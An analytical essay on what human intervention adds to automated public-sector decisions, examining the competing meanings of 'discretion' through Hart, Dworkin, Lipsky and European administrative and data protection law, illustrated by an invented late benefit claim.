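# What human intervention adds to automated decisions: the disputed idea of discretion

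## Human intervention and the meanings of discretion

An automated decision is a decision about a person that software produces, whether the software follows written rules, a statistical model or a language model. Public agencies use such software to check benefit claims, estimate whether a defendant will reoffend and choose which families a child-protection team should look into. Laws and policies that allow this often also require human intervention, meaning that a person must take part in the decision or be able to review and change it. Legislators seldom state what that person brings that the software lacks. Candidates include interpretation of rules, experience, empathy and moral ability, which are usually grouped under the word discretion. But lawyers, philosophers and scholars of public administration use that word for different things, so an argument about machines can go wrong by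 starting with one meaning and finishing with another.

### A claim that arrives late

The following case is invented, and later sections return to it. A benefit scheme gives people 14 days after a certain event to make a claim, "unless there is good cause" for a delay. One claim arrives after 19 days, and the software refuses it. The claimant asks for a review, and a reviewer at the agency reads a letter in the file explaining that the claimant was caring for a dying parent.

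The reviewer may add nothing except information. If the software compared two dates and nobody gave it the letter, the reviewer's advantage is having read the letter, and a better online form would remove some of that advantage. But after reading it, the reviewer still has to decide whether caring for a dying parent is a good cause, whether it accounts for all five days of delay, how much proof to ask of someone in that position, and whether the next claimant with a similar letter should get the same answer. People who think humans add something distinctive usually have these decisions in mind.

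### Where a person can act

Long before the claim reached a reviewer, somebody wrote the time limit and the exception, and somebody chose to let software enforce the limit. Their choices affect every late claimant, although they never meet the claimants themselves. The agency could also have had the software only recommend refusal and left the decision to an official. In the invented case, the software decides and a person reviews the result afterwards, typically because the claimant objected. That reviewer never sees the claimants who took the refusal as final and gave up.

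Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, uses "human oversight" only for judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular prediction or decision. His example is a judge deciding whether to follow a risk score when ruling on a defendant's release before trial. He distinguishes this from institutional ways of governing algorithms, such as public task forces. His own proposal mainly emphasizes the stage before the software is used, when an agency would have to justify it in writing and win public approval.

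The stage at which a person intervenes limits what they can contribute. Whoever drafts the time limit cannot know about this claimant's parent, while the reviewer knows but cannot change the limit for everybody else. So an argument that humans matter because they respond to the individual in front of them supports involving the official in the middle and the reviewer, but gives little reason to involve the drafter. Intervention also has to be meaningful, in the sense that it can affect the outcome. A reviewer whose screen offers only a button marked "confirm" can approve the decision but not change it.

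### What kind of software

Software that applies written rules calculates that the two dates are 19 days apart and issues a refusal. It can handle an exception only if a programmer has built one in, for instance as a tick-box list of accepted reasons. A claimant whose reason is not on the list has no way to enter it.

A statistical model could use a few thousand earlier late claims, and what officials did with them, to estimate how likely an official would be to accept this one. It would rely on whatever the agency happened to record, such as the length of the delay, the type of benefit and perhaps the claimant's age. If nobody recorded reasons for lateness, the dying parent would not affect the estimate.

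A language model, which developers train on very large amounts of text, can process the letter itself, the rule and the agency's guidance, and write an assessment of whether the claimant had good cause. This ability does not show whether the assessment can be trusted.

Claims about what machines lack often fit only one of these. Green writes that algorithms, unlike human decision-makers, stick to predetermined decision rules and cannot adapt reflexively to novel or marginal circumstances. That fully describes the date comparison. It describes the statistical model less well, since such a model can respond to combinations of facts that no programmer foresaw, though only within the columns of its data. The objection needs a new argument to apply to a language model, which can respond to a letter that nobody anticipated. The language model might still respond badly, inconsistently, or for reasons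 unrelated to the claimant's situation, but those complaints differ from rigidity and need different evidence.

### Rules and standards

A rule such as "within 14 days" fixes the outcome in advance, while a standard such as "good cause" leaves somebody to judge it when the case comes up. The invented scheme joins the two with the word "unless", as much real legislation does.

Green summarises the familiar contrast between rules, which bring consistency and predictability, and standards, which bring flexibility and sensitivity to the circumstances of a case. H. L. A. Hart, the Oxford legal philosopher, thought that a legal system needs both. Dajović, in *Hart's judicial discretion revisited*, quotes his explanation from *The Concept of Law* that people need some rules they can safely apply to themselves without asking an official, but that nobody can properly appreciate other questions until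 they arise in a concrete case. People can work out for themselves when a 14-day deadline expires, but whether someone had a good reason for missing it has to be judged case by case, because no drafter could list every such reason in advance.

A standard still limits what a decision-maker may decide. Dajović's example is "the best interests of the child", which a judge applies when deciding where a child will live after a divorce. The judge may weigh the child's wishes and age, the parents' health and money, and the quality of each relationship, among other things, with no common scale for comparing them. But the standard still rules out some answers. "Good cause" works in the same way on a smaller scale. The reviewer might consider how long the delay was, how demanding the caring was and whether anyone else could have sent the form. A claimant who simply preferred to wait has no good cause,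 and a reviewer who accepts a claim for an irrelevant reason, such as attractive handwriting, has misapplied the standard.

Rules do not remove every choice either. Suppose the claim had been postmarked on day 13 but held in a sorting office until day 19. The words "within 14 days" do not settle whether a claim is made when it is posted or when it arrives. Dajović notes that writers often contrast rules with discretion, whereas Hart thought that both rules and standards could give rise to it.

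### Four senses of discretion

Someone who remarks that the reviewer "has discretion" could mean any of several things, and the late claim shows how far apart they are.

Discretion as authority is the legal power to choose between outcomes. The reviewer has it only if someone has authorized them to turn the refusal into an acceptance. If the reviewer may only check that the software counted the days correctly, they lack this power, however persuasive the letter. A lawyer can establish whether the reviewer has it from the statute and the agency's delegations, without knowing anything about the reviewer as a person.

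Discretion as room is the choice that the rules leave open, by design or in practice. Here the words "good cause" leave it open by design. If the drafters had written "unless the claimant was in hospital", a reviewer with full power over late claims would have had almost no room in this one. The amount of room can also change while the text stays the same, for example when the agency issues twelve pages of guidance on what good cause means, or when supervisors stop checking acceptances.

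Discretion as a faculty is the judgement a person uses in making the choice. One reviewer notices that the claimant had no one else in the house to help and knows from earlier files that five days is a short delay for such a period. Another reads the same page and misses both points. *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues, 2021) divides human discretion in child-welfare work into professional expertise, value judgements and heuristic decision-making, or deciding by rules of thumb. Including rules of thumb is useful because it avoids defining discretion as wise judgement.

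Researchers measure discretion as conduct, meaning departures from a rule or recommendation and differences in how people decide similar cases. Suppose that the reviewer accepts 60 late claims out of 100 and a colleague accepts 20 out of 100 similar ones (these numbers are invented too). The gap might mean that one of them notices something the other misses, that one is more lenient, or that one sometimes approves claims without checking them properly. An override, meaning a human decision that departs from the software's output, looks the same in the records whatever its cause. Anyone who infers good judgement from overrides, or bad judgement from inconsistency, therefore also needs to show what caused them.

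Scholars tend to mix these senses within academic fields as well as between them. Saxena and colleagues observe that scholars of public administration use "discretion" for both the latitude officials have (room) and the value-laden choices they make within it (faculty). Researchers who study how people use computers approach the subject through design, asking how to build people's tacit knowledge and values into a system.

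### Dworkin and the hole in the doughnut

The best-known image of discretion comes from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (1967), who in *The Model of Rules* compared the room to choose to the hole in a doughnut, which exists only because a ring of restriction surrounds it. One should therefore always ask which standards form the ring, and whose they are. In the late claim they include the time limit, the words "good cause", the agency's guidance, its earlier decisions and the general law against discrimination. These standards already settle a claim that arrives on day 12, so nobody has a choice to make.

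Dworkin then distinguished weak and strong senses of the word. If a lieutenant orders a sergeant to pick his five most experienced men, the sergeant has discretion in a weak sense, because he cannot apply the order's standard mechanically. A baseball umpire who rules on whether the runner or the ball reached second base first has discretion in another weak sense, because no one can overturn his ruling. But if the lieutenant tells the sergeant to pick any five men he likes, the sergeant has discretion in the strong sense, because the person who gave him the power set no standard for its use. In lecture notes on the article, MIT OpenCourseWare labels the umpire's kind "finality" and the strong kind "freedom from standards set by the authority granting discretion". Even then, others can criticize the sergeant's choice as foolish or unfair, though they must appeal to some standard other than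 his orders.

By this measure, the reviewer of the late claim has weak discretion, because the reviewer must apply the "good cause" standard and can apply it wrongly. Whether the reviewer's decision is also final depends on whether a tribunal can hear an appeal. If the scheme had provided only that the agency "may accept a late claim", without indicating the grounds, the reviewer would have had something much closer to strong discretion.

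The distinction matters because defenders and critics of human intervention often both assume that reviewers have strong discretion. Defenders praise the freedom to be merciful, and critics object to unelected officials doing as they please. A reviewer applying "good cause" is bound by a standard, but applying it takes judgement, so the quality of the review depends on how good that judgement is.

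### Hart between whim and rule

Dworkin's image describes the hole, the space in which a person has discretion. Hart had already tried to describe what a person does in that space, although hardly anyone knew. In November 1956, as a visiting professor at Harvard Law School, he gave a talk to a faculty discussion group and then wrote it up for the members. The essay stayed in two colleagues' papers for more than half a century before the *Harvard Law Review* published it as *Discretion* (2013).

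Hart looked at how people use the word "discretion" in ordinary life. Shaw recounts in *H. L. A. Hart's Lost Essay* that Hart began with cases at either extreme. A guest who takes a martini rather than a sherry, and explains only that he likes it better, is merely choosing, because he appeals to no principle and invites no criticism. At the other extreme, a man who wants to sharpen a pencil opens a drawer containing a knife, three spoons and two forks, and takes the knife. It would be absurd to say he used discretion, since nothing else in the drawer would do. Someone who stands up for the national anthem does not use discretion either, because a clear rule covers the situation.

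Hart placed between these extremes a young hostess giving her first dinner party, who must decide whether to lay out the old silver knives. They are beautiful but heavy and blunt, some guests may find them showy, and one guest is an elderly judge with shaky hands. She thinks through what might go wrong, weighs the considerations against each other and consults an experienced older woman, who recommends the second-best set and gives her reasons.

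Hart drew six features from the example, and the late claim has nearly all of them. There is no clearly right decision. The scheme's aims of helping people in need and running in an orderly way are vague, though some results would plainly be bad. The consequences are uncertain, since the reviewer cannot tell whether leniency now will bring more late claims next year. Several values bear on the decision, and no rule ranks them. Words such as "wise" and "sound" suit the decision better than "right" and "wrong". Afterwards, the reviewer can either justify the decision by honestly retracing how she weighed the considerations, or point to its success, which Hart called vindication.

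The reviewer resembles the hostess less when it comes to vindication. The hostess finds out the same night whether the party worked, but the reviewer rarely hears about the claimant again, and it is hard to say what event would prove the acceptance wise. Hart believed that people improve at discretion through a series of vindications, each of which teaches them new factors to look out for. An official who never learns the results has little to learn from in this way, and must rely on colleagues, appeals and reflection.

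Hart set a demanding standard for discretion, which he called an intellectual virtue and "a near-synonym for practical wisdom", the ability to see what a particular situation calls for. By that standard, a reviewer who accepts the claim because it is a sunny morning has not exercised discretion. An administrator who uses the word to mean authority would say that the reviewer exercised discretion carelessly. Both can be right because they mean different things by the word. Shaw objects that Hart never explained in any detail how the demand for reasons limits what a decider may choose.

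Hart said that the relevant reasons depend on how the choice arose. He called discretion express or avowed when lawmakers openly hand over a choice, as with "good cause", and tacit or concealed when a rule that seemed complete gives no single answer, as with the delayed envelope. Consistency with the rest of the law weighs heavily in tacit discretion but may count for very little in avowed discretion, so a reviewer who treats the two alike will handle one of them badly. Hart thought neither kind would ever disappear, because lawmakers cannot foresee every fact or settle every aim in advance.

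Hart also held that in this area reasonable and honest people may differ even when they know all the facts. Dworkin's article rejected the idea that judges have strong discretion when the rules don't settle a case. He argued that legal principles still bind them. This disagreement affects how to evaluate decisions on the late claim. If the claim has a correct answer, one could in principle score humans and software for accuracy. If it has several defensible answers, such a score measures agreement with whoever wrote the answer key, and it is fairer to examine how each decider reached its result and whether the reasons are sound. For a standard as loose as "good cause", Hart's view seems more plausible in borderline cases, although many letters will clearly meet the standard or clearly fail it.

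Paul Freund, a Harvard colleague, had asked Hart about the psychological conditions for a sound use of discretion, a question Hart declined to take up. He replied in the essay that once we understand what exercising discretion is, and what counts as doing it well in a given field, no independent psychological question will remain, though he added that he might very well be wrong. The question made little difference when the deciders were human, but it is harder to set aside when software makes decisions. A machine that could weigh the proper factors and defend the result might qualify as exercising discretion, unless the weighing also takes a certain kind of mind, in which case Freund's question remains.

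### Lipsky and the crowded office

Hart and Dworkin wrote mostly about judges, who have time to consider a case and who write opinions. The American political scientist Michael Lipsky studied schools, police and welfare departments, lower courts and legal services offices. He called the people there who apply policy to particular individuals "street-level bureaucrats". In *Street-level Bureaucracy*, he contrasts the caseworker with a drill sergeant, who is at ease processing people in bulk because he can make recruits stand tall and march in step without knowing anything about their state of mind or history. The public expects a caseworker to respond to each individual, but the volume of work pushes her towards treating them as a mass.

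Officials' working conditions give them a kind of discretion that no drafter intended. Policies have vague and conflicting goals, situations are unpredictable, and clients are "non-voluntary", in the words of the abstract of Lipsky's *Toward a Theory of Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1998), so they cannot take their business elsewhere. On Lipsky's account, officials' discretion comes more from coping with these conditions than from any wish to follow their own values, and the sum of their coping is, in effect, the policy that citizens experience.

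Deleting the words "unless there is good cause" would therefore not abolish discretion over the late claim. An official with forty files to close by evening would still choose which letters to read to the end, whether to telephone the claimant, and whether to date the claim from the day the form arrived or the day the claimant first rang to ask for one. She can make these choices without being given the authority to make them, and some may exceed the authority she has. She makes many of them in haste, without any real judgement.

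Lipsky called this position an "essential paradox". Officials should treat everyone equally by following rules fixed in advance, and should also use discretion to respond to each case, but more of one means less of the other. Green uses the paradox to explain why governments want both algorithms and people to oversee them. Discretion is attractive, Green writes, chiefly because it lets officials adapt decisions to complex or novel situations, but it also causes unease because it depends on the judgement and morality of whoever is on duty. This explains why people want someone to read the letter, but it also suggests that that person will often work under the same conditions that made officials process people in bulk before any software arrived.

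The late claim can go wrong in two different ways. The reviewer may have full legal authority to accept it but lack the faculty, being too tired, inexperienced or indifferent to see why the letter matters. A language model might read the same letter, weigh the delay against its cause and give reasons that an experienced official would gladly sign, while no law empowers it to decide anything. If it can do that reliably, it has the faculty, or something close to it, without the authority. When legislators insist that a human be able to step in, are they trying to secure the authority or the faculty?

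## Why discretion became the usual word

Most laws on human intervention give a person the authority to change a decision but leave open what abilities that person needs. People nevertheless call the human contribution "discretion", which sounds like an ability. Administrative law helped to establish the word, because several countries forbid full automation where an official has discretion. Data protection law reinforced this usage by assessing an intervention according to whether the person could have changed the outcome. Scholars of public administration had long used the word for the choices officials make when applying a policy to a citizen.

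### Germany and Finland stop the software at discretion

Germany recognised fully automated administrative decisions at federal level in 2017. Under Section 35a of its Administrative Procedure Act (Lexmea, *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*), an authority may issue a decision entirely by automatic means if a legal provision permits it and there is neither discretion (*Ermessen*) nor a margin of assessment (*Beurteilungsspielraum*).

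*Artificial Intelligence and Administrative Discretion* (Covilla, 2024) gives an example that helps to separate these two. A town inspector must first judge whether a seller's fruit is "rotten", a word the law does not define, and then choose between closing the shop, fining the owner and publishing the finding in the local newspaper. German lawyers call the choice among consequences *Ermessen*. A margin of assessment concerns the condition, here whether the fruit is rotten, and exists only in the limited cases where courts leave the final decision on that condition to the official.

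Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer (2026), in *Germany*, report a common view that legislators set the limit to confine full automation to simple decisions that software can manage and courts can fully review. Section 35a also leaves it to the legislature to choose suitable procedures, so an agency cannot automate whatever it likes. There are few practical examples so far, mainly broadcasting fee notices and vehicle registration. If an agency let software exercise discretion anyway, the decision would be unlawful and possibly void.

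Suppose that the scheme obliges the agency to accept a late claim if there was good cause for the delay, and that a court can decide for itself whether the agency understood "good cause" correctly. The agency then has no choice of consequence and no margin of assessment, so a German lawyer could class the decision as bound, even though the reviewer has to think hard about it. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer give a real example of such a phrase, "prevailing public interest". Courts can review how it is applied, but some scholars consider it beyond the capabilities of algorithms and would like section 35a to exclude such decisions too. Nothing in the legislative history supports so broad a reading.

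Section 35a would not govern a benefit claim anyway, because Germany has separate procedural codes for tax and social welfare. Both codes permit full automation if there is no reason for officials to handle the individual case. The authority must also consider relevant facts that a claimant supplies and the automated process would miss. The letter about the dying parent would therefore count because it is relevant, whether or not anyone had discretion. This test, which does not mention discretion, comes closer to what worries people about the late claim.

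Covilla reports that German critics of section 35a also object that German law already accepted decisions in which no human took part, such as the tacit consent that follows when an authority lets a deadline pass. Some scholars add traffic lights, which German law treats as general orders to road users. The limit remains, and the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes für den Bürokratierückbau im Bereich des Bundesministeriums des Innern* (2026), the federal government's bill of January 2026 to cut bureaucracy, would amend other parts of the Act but leave section 35a unchanged.

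In 2023, Finnish legislators adopted a broader definition of discretion than Germany's, so the same claim might involve discretion in Finland but not in Germany. A Finnish authority may automate a decision only if nothing in it needs case-by-case discretion, or if an official has already assessed the parts that do. The authority must determine in advance which types of decision qualify. Discretion includes interpreting vague terms and weighing individual circumstances, so deciding whether someone had "good cause" would involve discretion whatever technology the agency used. An official could assess the letter and let the software calculate the payment.

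### The Spanish reserve of humanity

Juli Ponce Solé, a Spanish professor of administrative law, turned this kind of limit into a doctrine. In a 2019 article, he argued for a "reserve of humanity", under which the law keeps certain decisions for humans, and he recommended banning AI from the exercise of discretionary powers. He relies partly on the claim that machines cannot reason abductively, which means inferring the most likely explanation for a set of facts.

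Spanish national law does not go so far. Cerrillo-i-Martínez (2026), in *Spain*, explains that Law 40/2015 defines an automated administrative action as one that an authority performs entirely by electronic means, without an employee's direct intervention. Because the definition contains no exception for discretion, Covilla concludes that Spanish authorities may automate discretionary decisions. The government's 2021 Charter of Digital Rights is closer to Ponce Solé's position. It says that only people should make discretionary decisions, unless regulations allow automation with suitable guarantees. But the Charter is not binding, and the exception would let legislators remove this restriction whenever they chose.

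Some regions have firmer rules. In 2021, Aragon ruled out automated action wherever officials must apply "subjective decision-making criteria". Catalonia's Law 26/2010 allows automation only for acts that an authority can program on objective criteria and parameters. These rules depend on the kind of reasoning a decision needs, so they would plausibly cover decisions about "good cause" even if a lawyer denied that the agency had any discretion. The national statute on public employees instead reserves for civil servants the functions that involve public powers, a rule based on the official's status that does not mention their judgement.

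Alejandro Huergo Lora, another Spanish administrative lawyer, opposes a general ban. He thinks an authority can perfectly validly use an algorithm's prediction as one factor among others in a discretionary decision. Cerrillo-i-Martínez thinks no single answer fits every case, because decisions made by electronic means may sometimes be as good as people's or better. Covilla would allow AI where discretion consists of finding correlations and making predictions, for instance when a town decides which fruit sellers to inspect or a transport authority allocates its staff.

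The best argument for a reserve is that a legislature hands over a choice so that somebody will think about it. According to Covilla, European law expects that person to gather enough relevant information and to give reasons that allow those affected to understand and challenge the decision. The official brings knowledge, experience and a grasp of the context. These expectations make sense for a late claim, and even more for a decision about where a child should live, but much less for the inspection rota, although the rota may involve more discretion than either. A reserve that covers every discretionary power protects many choices that nobody has reason to protect. Covilla's proposal has the advantage that it depends on what a particular choice requires, but it leaves open the harder problem of saying when a choice requires more than a prediction.

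### Legislators and judges who drew the line elsewhere

Laws can limit automated decisions without excluding discretionary ones. Bavaria's Digital Act of 2022 permits fully automated decisions without the restrictions in section 35a, although seven other German states copied them. Bavarian authorities must regularly check that their algorithms are appropriate, objective and cost-effective. They must also offer advice, information and hearings by non-digital means, with contact details that are easy to find, but the person a claimant reaches need not have any discretion over the decision.

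Austria's General Administrative Procedure Act, by contrast, requires a human to approve even an authority's routine decisions, according to an Austrian Parliament text about a draft that would permit fully automated ones. Special laws already provide for some benefits, such as family allowance, without an application. The approval requirement can hardly rest on the value of human discretion, since it applies equally where the official has none.

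Galetta and D'Ancona (2026), in *Italy*, find no statutory definition of an automated decision in Italian law, only a general instruction to authorities to use automated tools for efficiency. The Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, had to fill this gap in 2019, in disputes over software that had assigned teachers to schools around the country. In April it approved of automation for standardised procedures without discretion, and held that any discretion must be exercised earlier, when the administration designs the software. In December it went further and saw no reason in principle to confine algorithms to non-discretionary decisions, provided that a human could check the result and confirm or reject it. Italy's AI law of 2025 gives AI a supporting role in public administration and makes a person solely responsible for the decision. None of these steps relies on banning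 automation wherever a decision involves discretion.

A bolder proposal came from Estonia, which Ferrari Zumbini (2026), in *Regulatory Framework*, treats as a special case because digital government is part of the structure of its public sector. According to Covilla, a draft amendment to Estonia's procedure act would have let expert systems, meaning software that applies rules written by specialists, take discretionary decisions. Internal guidelines would have listed the alternatives the software could consider. Critics objected that the draft excluded machine learning and did not identify the decisions for which human judgement is essential. The guidelines raise a deeper problem, because an agency that lists the options beforehand and programs the choice among them has used up its discretion before any claim arrives, and the software only applies a rule.

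In Denmark, legislators have tried to change the law to suit the software. Since 2018 ministries have had to prepare bills with digital administration in mind, using simple rules and, where appropriate, objective criteria that allow automated processing. A Danish drafter faced with the invented scheme might replace "unless there is good cause" with a list of accepted reasons, or extend the time limit to 30 days. With the longer limit, this claimant would succeed without anyone having to read about the parent, but somebody with an equally good reason and a delay of 31 days would lose. The programme treats discretion as a feature of legislation that drafters can reduce, though it does not oblige ministries to remove every such judgement.

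Administrative law explains much of why "discretion" became the usual word. Lawyers in Germany, Finland and Spain argue about automation by asking whether a decision is discretionary, and those who favour more automation have to argue in the same terms. Legal systems disagree about how far discretionary decisions may be automated, which shows that legislatures choose whether to tie discretion to human beings.

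### Power over the outcome in data protection law

Article 22(1) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects for them. The right does not apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, that EU or national law authorises, or that the person has explicitly consented to. If the exception rests on a contract or consent, Article 22(3) guarantees at least the right to obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. If it rests on a law, as it often will for a public agency, that law must provide suitable safeguards.

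A company could try to escape these rules by inventing a role for someone to oversee the software. European data protection authorities anticipated this in their 2018 guidelines, which Koulu (2020) summarises in *Proceduralizing control and discretion*. The guidelines require the overseer to have the authority and competence to change the decision. "Authority" is a legal power that an outsider can verify from a job description. "Competence" suggests the faculty of judgement, but it could equally mean legal training, knowledge of the software or the ability to see why a letter matters.

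The Court of Justice of the EU considered the influence of automated scores in the SCHUFA case of 2023. Schufa, a German company, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts and sells these scores to banks. It argued, in effect, that the bank made the decision. The Court held that the score itself counts as an automated decision if it significantly determines the bank's refusal of credit. This applies even when a bank employee signs the refusal, provided the bank relies heavily on the score.

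Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer recount a commentator's objection that the Court replaced a clear criterion with an uncertain one. It is fairly easy to establish whether a human took part, but much harder to establish how far the machine influenced them. The objection has some merit. As with overrides, the cause cannot be determined from the records alone, since an official who confirms 98 of 100 recommended refusals may have read every file or none. But the older criterion was clear only because it left out the machine's influence, so a bank could have satisfied it with an employee who never disagreed with the machine.

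The Amsterdam Court of Appeal faced a similar problem in 2023, when drivers challenged Uber's decisions to close their accounts for suspected fraud. Uber said employees had reviewed the cases, and a lower court had accepted this in 2021. The appeal judges found that Uber had not shown that the employees' role was much more than symbolic. In a 2025 consultation on meaningful human intervention, the Dutch data protection authority noted that conditions such as time pressure and unclear presentation of the software's results can affect what a reviewer decides.

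The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 put the idea into British statute by adding Article 22A to the UK GDPR, under which a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Whoever applies the test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. In November 2025, the European Commission also proposed rewording the EU's Article 22, mainly to clarify that a company may automate a decision for a contract even if a human could have made it. Neither text describes what the human should contribute.

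Article 14 of the EU's AI Act contains the fullest description of the human overseer. It covers high-risk systems, including software that assesses eligibility for public benefits. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Every item on this demanding list concerns the overseer's relation to the machine. An official could meet all of them without understanding what five days mean to someone whose parent is dying. The duties do not apply yet, because an amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

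| Legal text | Role of the human | Human qualities it names |
|---|---|---|
| German section 35a | Must take part where there is discretion or a margin of assessment | None |
| Spanish Charter of Digital Rights | Takes discretionary decisions, with exceptions | None |
| GDPR Article 22(3) | Intervenes at the person's request | None |
| Guidelines of 2018 | Can change the decision | Competence, without a definition |
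| SCHUFA judgment | Must not leave the score to determine the result | None |
| UK Article 22A | Has a meaningful part in the decision | None |
| AI Act Article 14 | Monitors, overrides and stops the system | Understanding of the system, awareness of automation bias |

No text in the table mentions empathy, experience of life or moral judgement. Legislators may have had such qualities in mind, and may have deliberately avoided naming them because a court can hardly test whether an official was wise. Most of the data protection texts do not mention discretion either, so they cannot be the origin of the word. They contributed indirectly, by making the test whether someone could have decided otherwise. A lawyer who wants one word for what that person must have will choose "discretion".

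### A word that researchers already had

Lipsky and his successors studied discretion chiefly as a question of how far elected politicians and managers can control front-line officials' decisions. Early studies of government computing also dealt with control. Koulu discusses Kenneth Laudon's 1974 work on why American administrative reformers welcomed computers. The reformers hoped for rational, efficient government without a political fight over its aims. Laudon found that when a central authority outside the organisation set the objectives, computing tended to serve cost savings, central control and the surveillance of employees, whereas organisations that set their own objectives concentrated more on the quality of their internal work.

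In research of this kind, when an official loses discretion, someone else gains it. Koulu describes decisions moving "upstream", away from street-level bureaucrats and towards the system's architects and the specialists who advise them. In the example of the late claim, if the agency replaces "good cause" with a tick-box list, whoever writes the list takes over the reviewer's choice and makes it once for everybody.

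Researchers in human-computer interaction first focused on the person operating the machine. Lisanne Bainbridge observed in 1983 that automation removes an operator's routine tasks and leaves the difficult ones, monitoring and taking over. Shoshana Zuboff described in 1988 how it broke skilled work into fragments that needed no prior skill, and how employees lost their sense of control. Their central concerns were skill, attention and task design. Discretion entered the field later, partly through borrowing from other fields. *Street-Level Algorithms* (2019), by Ali Alkhatib and Michael Bernstein, adapts Lipsky's phrase for its title. It contrasts officials, who can rethink a rule while deciding an unusual case, with algorithms, which improve only after someone has corrected their mistakes.

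Saxena and colleagues made the borrowing explicit in their framework for child-welfare software, which combines human discretion with bureaucratic processes and algorithmic decision-making. A scholar of public administration who heard that a tool had reduced discretion would want to know who now controls the caseworker, while a designer using the framework would want to know what expertise the agency had lost. "Loss of discretion" can therefore mean a shift of power or a loss of knowledge, and a tool can cause either without the other. For example, an agency might let a caseworker override every recommendation but give her so many cases that she has no time to use what she knows.

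This inheritance explains why English-language researchers already had the word when they began to study algorithms in government. It cannot explain section 35a, since German lawyers had their own concept of *Ermessen* and were already writing about automated administration in the 1950s. The research tradition probably did more to spread the word than to establish it. It let people who study caseworkers, people who design software and people who interpret statutes believe they were discussing the same thing.

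### Koulu on discretion and the encounter

Riikka Koulu, a legal scholar at the University of Helsinki, argues most directly that discretion belongs at the centre. She thinks automation lets lawyers see their own assumptions. As long as every judge and caseworker was human, nobody had to explain why fair procedure required humans. Now that software can do some of this work, lawyers do have to explain it. Koulu's answer is that legal institutions have depended on people so thoroughly that humans are "the implicit medium of law".

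Koulu starts from the enthusiasm for human oversight in EU policy. A 2020 European Commission white paper described several forms of it. A person might have to validate a result before it took effect, so that only a human could reject an application for social security. A person might review the result afterwards, as with a refused credit card, or watch the system in operation and have a button to stop it. Designers might also build in limits, like those that make a driverless car return control to its driver in certain situations. Under the strictest of these forms, the software in the invented case could not have refused the late claim. Yet Koulu finds little in the policy documents about how the overseer and the system must interact for oversight to protect anyone.

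Koulu also doubts that people make good overseers, because routine monitoring bores them and constant alerts wear them out. She thinks oversight attracts policymakers because it suits procedures that already centre on people, and because it is easy to prove from a log that somebody pressed the button. She warns that oversight may become a value in itself, an empty procedure used to justify the automation. It can also harm the overseer. She cites Madeleine Elish's idea of a "moral crumple zone", in which a person who had little control over a system takes the blame for its failure.

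Koulu asks where the human element lies in legal decisions in order to find out what a worthwhile overseer would have to preserve. She locates it in the decision-maker's discretion and in the encounter, the meeting where people feel heard. She concentrates on discretion because procedural law emphasizes the judge's perspective.

In Koulu's account, discretion lets judges apply a general rule sensibly to an exceptional case. It also renews the law, since creative decisions become precedents for later ones. But the same freedom permits arbitrary decisions, so legal systems both protect and limit it. Guarantees of independence and impartiality protect the judge's freedom, while personal responsibility, public proceedings and sanctions for misuse restrain it. Koulu regards this balance between freedom and control as the logic by which legal processes operate. A reform that prevented arbitrary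 decisions by removing discretion would therefore damage the legal process.

The duty to give reasons connects discretion to the encounter. Written reasons let others check how the decision-maker used the freedom, and they show the parties, especially those who lose, that someone considered what they said. Koulu argues that in an exceptional case general clauses are not enough, and the reasons have to reflect what the decision-maker heard. A reviewer who turned down the late claim would need to address the caring and the five days. "No good cause shown" could apply to any claimant and would not show this one that anybody had read the letter.

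Koulu notes that statutes, decrees, internal guidelines and office habits already confined officials before algorithms, and that courts and agencies have long produced standard decisions in which, as she puts it, the human is already out of the loop. Discretion and the encounter become decisive in exceptional circumstances, when the routine does not apply. But she worries that designers will model software on existing tasks without understanding what those tasks achieve. Drawing on the philosopher Antoinette Rouvroy, she suggests that the apparent inefficiencies of court procedure, with its pauses and silences, may create the space in which discretion works, and that streamlining the procedure could inadvertently remove that space. She therefore wants automation to be designed around the functions that human tasks serve. She also thinks that turning decision-makers into overseers may speed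 up the loss of discretion that oversight was supposed to prevent.

Koulu's account of what lawyers assume is persuasive. The balance she describes is visible in the institutions, and it explains why the same people can demand both more discretion and more control. Her account is less complete as a defence of human decision-makers. She observes that we attribute to humans an ability to give decisions legitimacy and perceive this task as fundamentally impossible for machines, but this describes a belief without justifying it. A sceptic could accept all of it and reply that legal systems built their safeguards around humans because, until recently, they had no alternative. An answer would have to explain which human abilities the safeguards rely on and why software could not supply them. Koulu mentions creativity, common sense and an understanding of exceptional circumstances, but she does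 not analyse these abilities because her subject is legal procedure.

### A power taken for a quality

In ordinary English, a person of discretion is sensible and tactful. In a statute, discretion is a choice that the legislator left to someone. When the law reserves discretion for people, it gives them the power to choose. This implies nothing about human minds, but switching between the two meanings makes it seem to show that people have a quality called discretion that software lacks.

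Legal practice shows that discretion as a power is only loosely connected to discretion as a quality of judgement. German lawyers say that discretion shrinks to zero when the facts leave only one lawful option, and Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer note that an automated decision may then be lawful. Internal guidelines that commit an agency to using its discretion in one way are a borderline case. Officials are no less perceptive when their discretion shrinks in this way. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer also warn that officials who work with decision-support software may stop exercising the discretion the law gives them and accept its recommendations uncritically. A person can evidently hold the power without using any judgement. Legislators can also give software the power to decide, as the Bavarian act allows, without making it any more perceptive.

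Legislators still have a sensible reason to draw the line at discretion. They cannot test every official's wisdom, but they can specify who may decide what, and a power to choose is a rough sign that wisdom might be useful. However, a statistical model could handle some discretionary decisions, such as drawing up an inspection rota, while the test in section 35a may miss a "good cause" decision that depends on understanding one family's circumstances. A reviewer who reads "good cause" in the light of the letter is interpreting a rule and trying to do justice to a single case, whether or not a lawyer would call that discretion.

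## Interpretation and justice in the individual case

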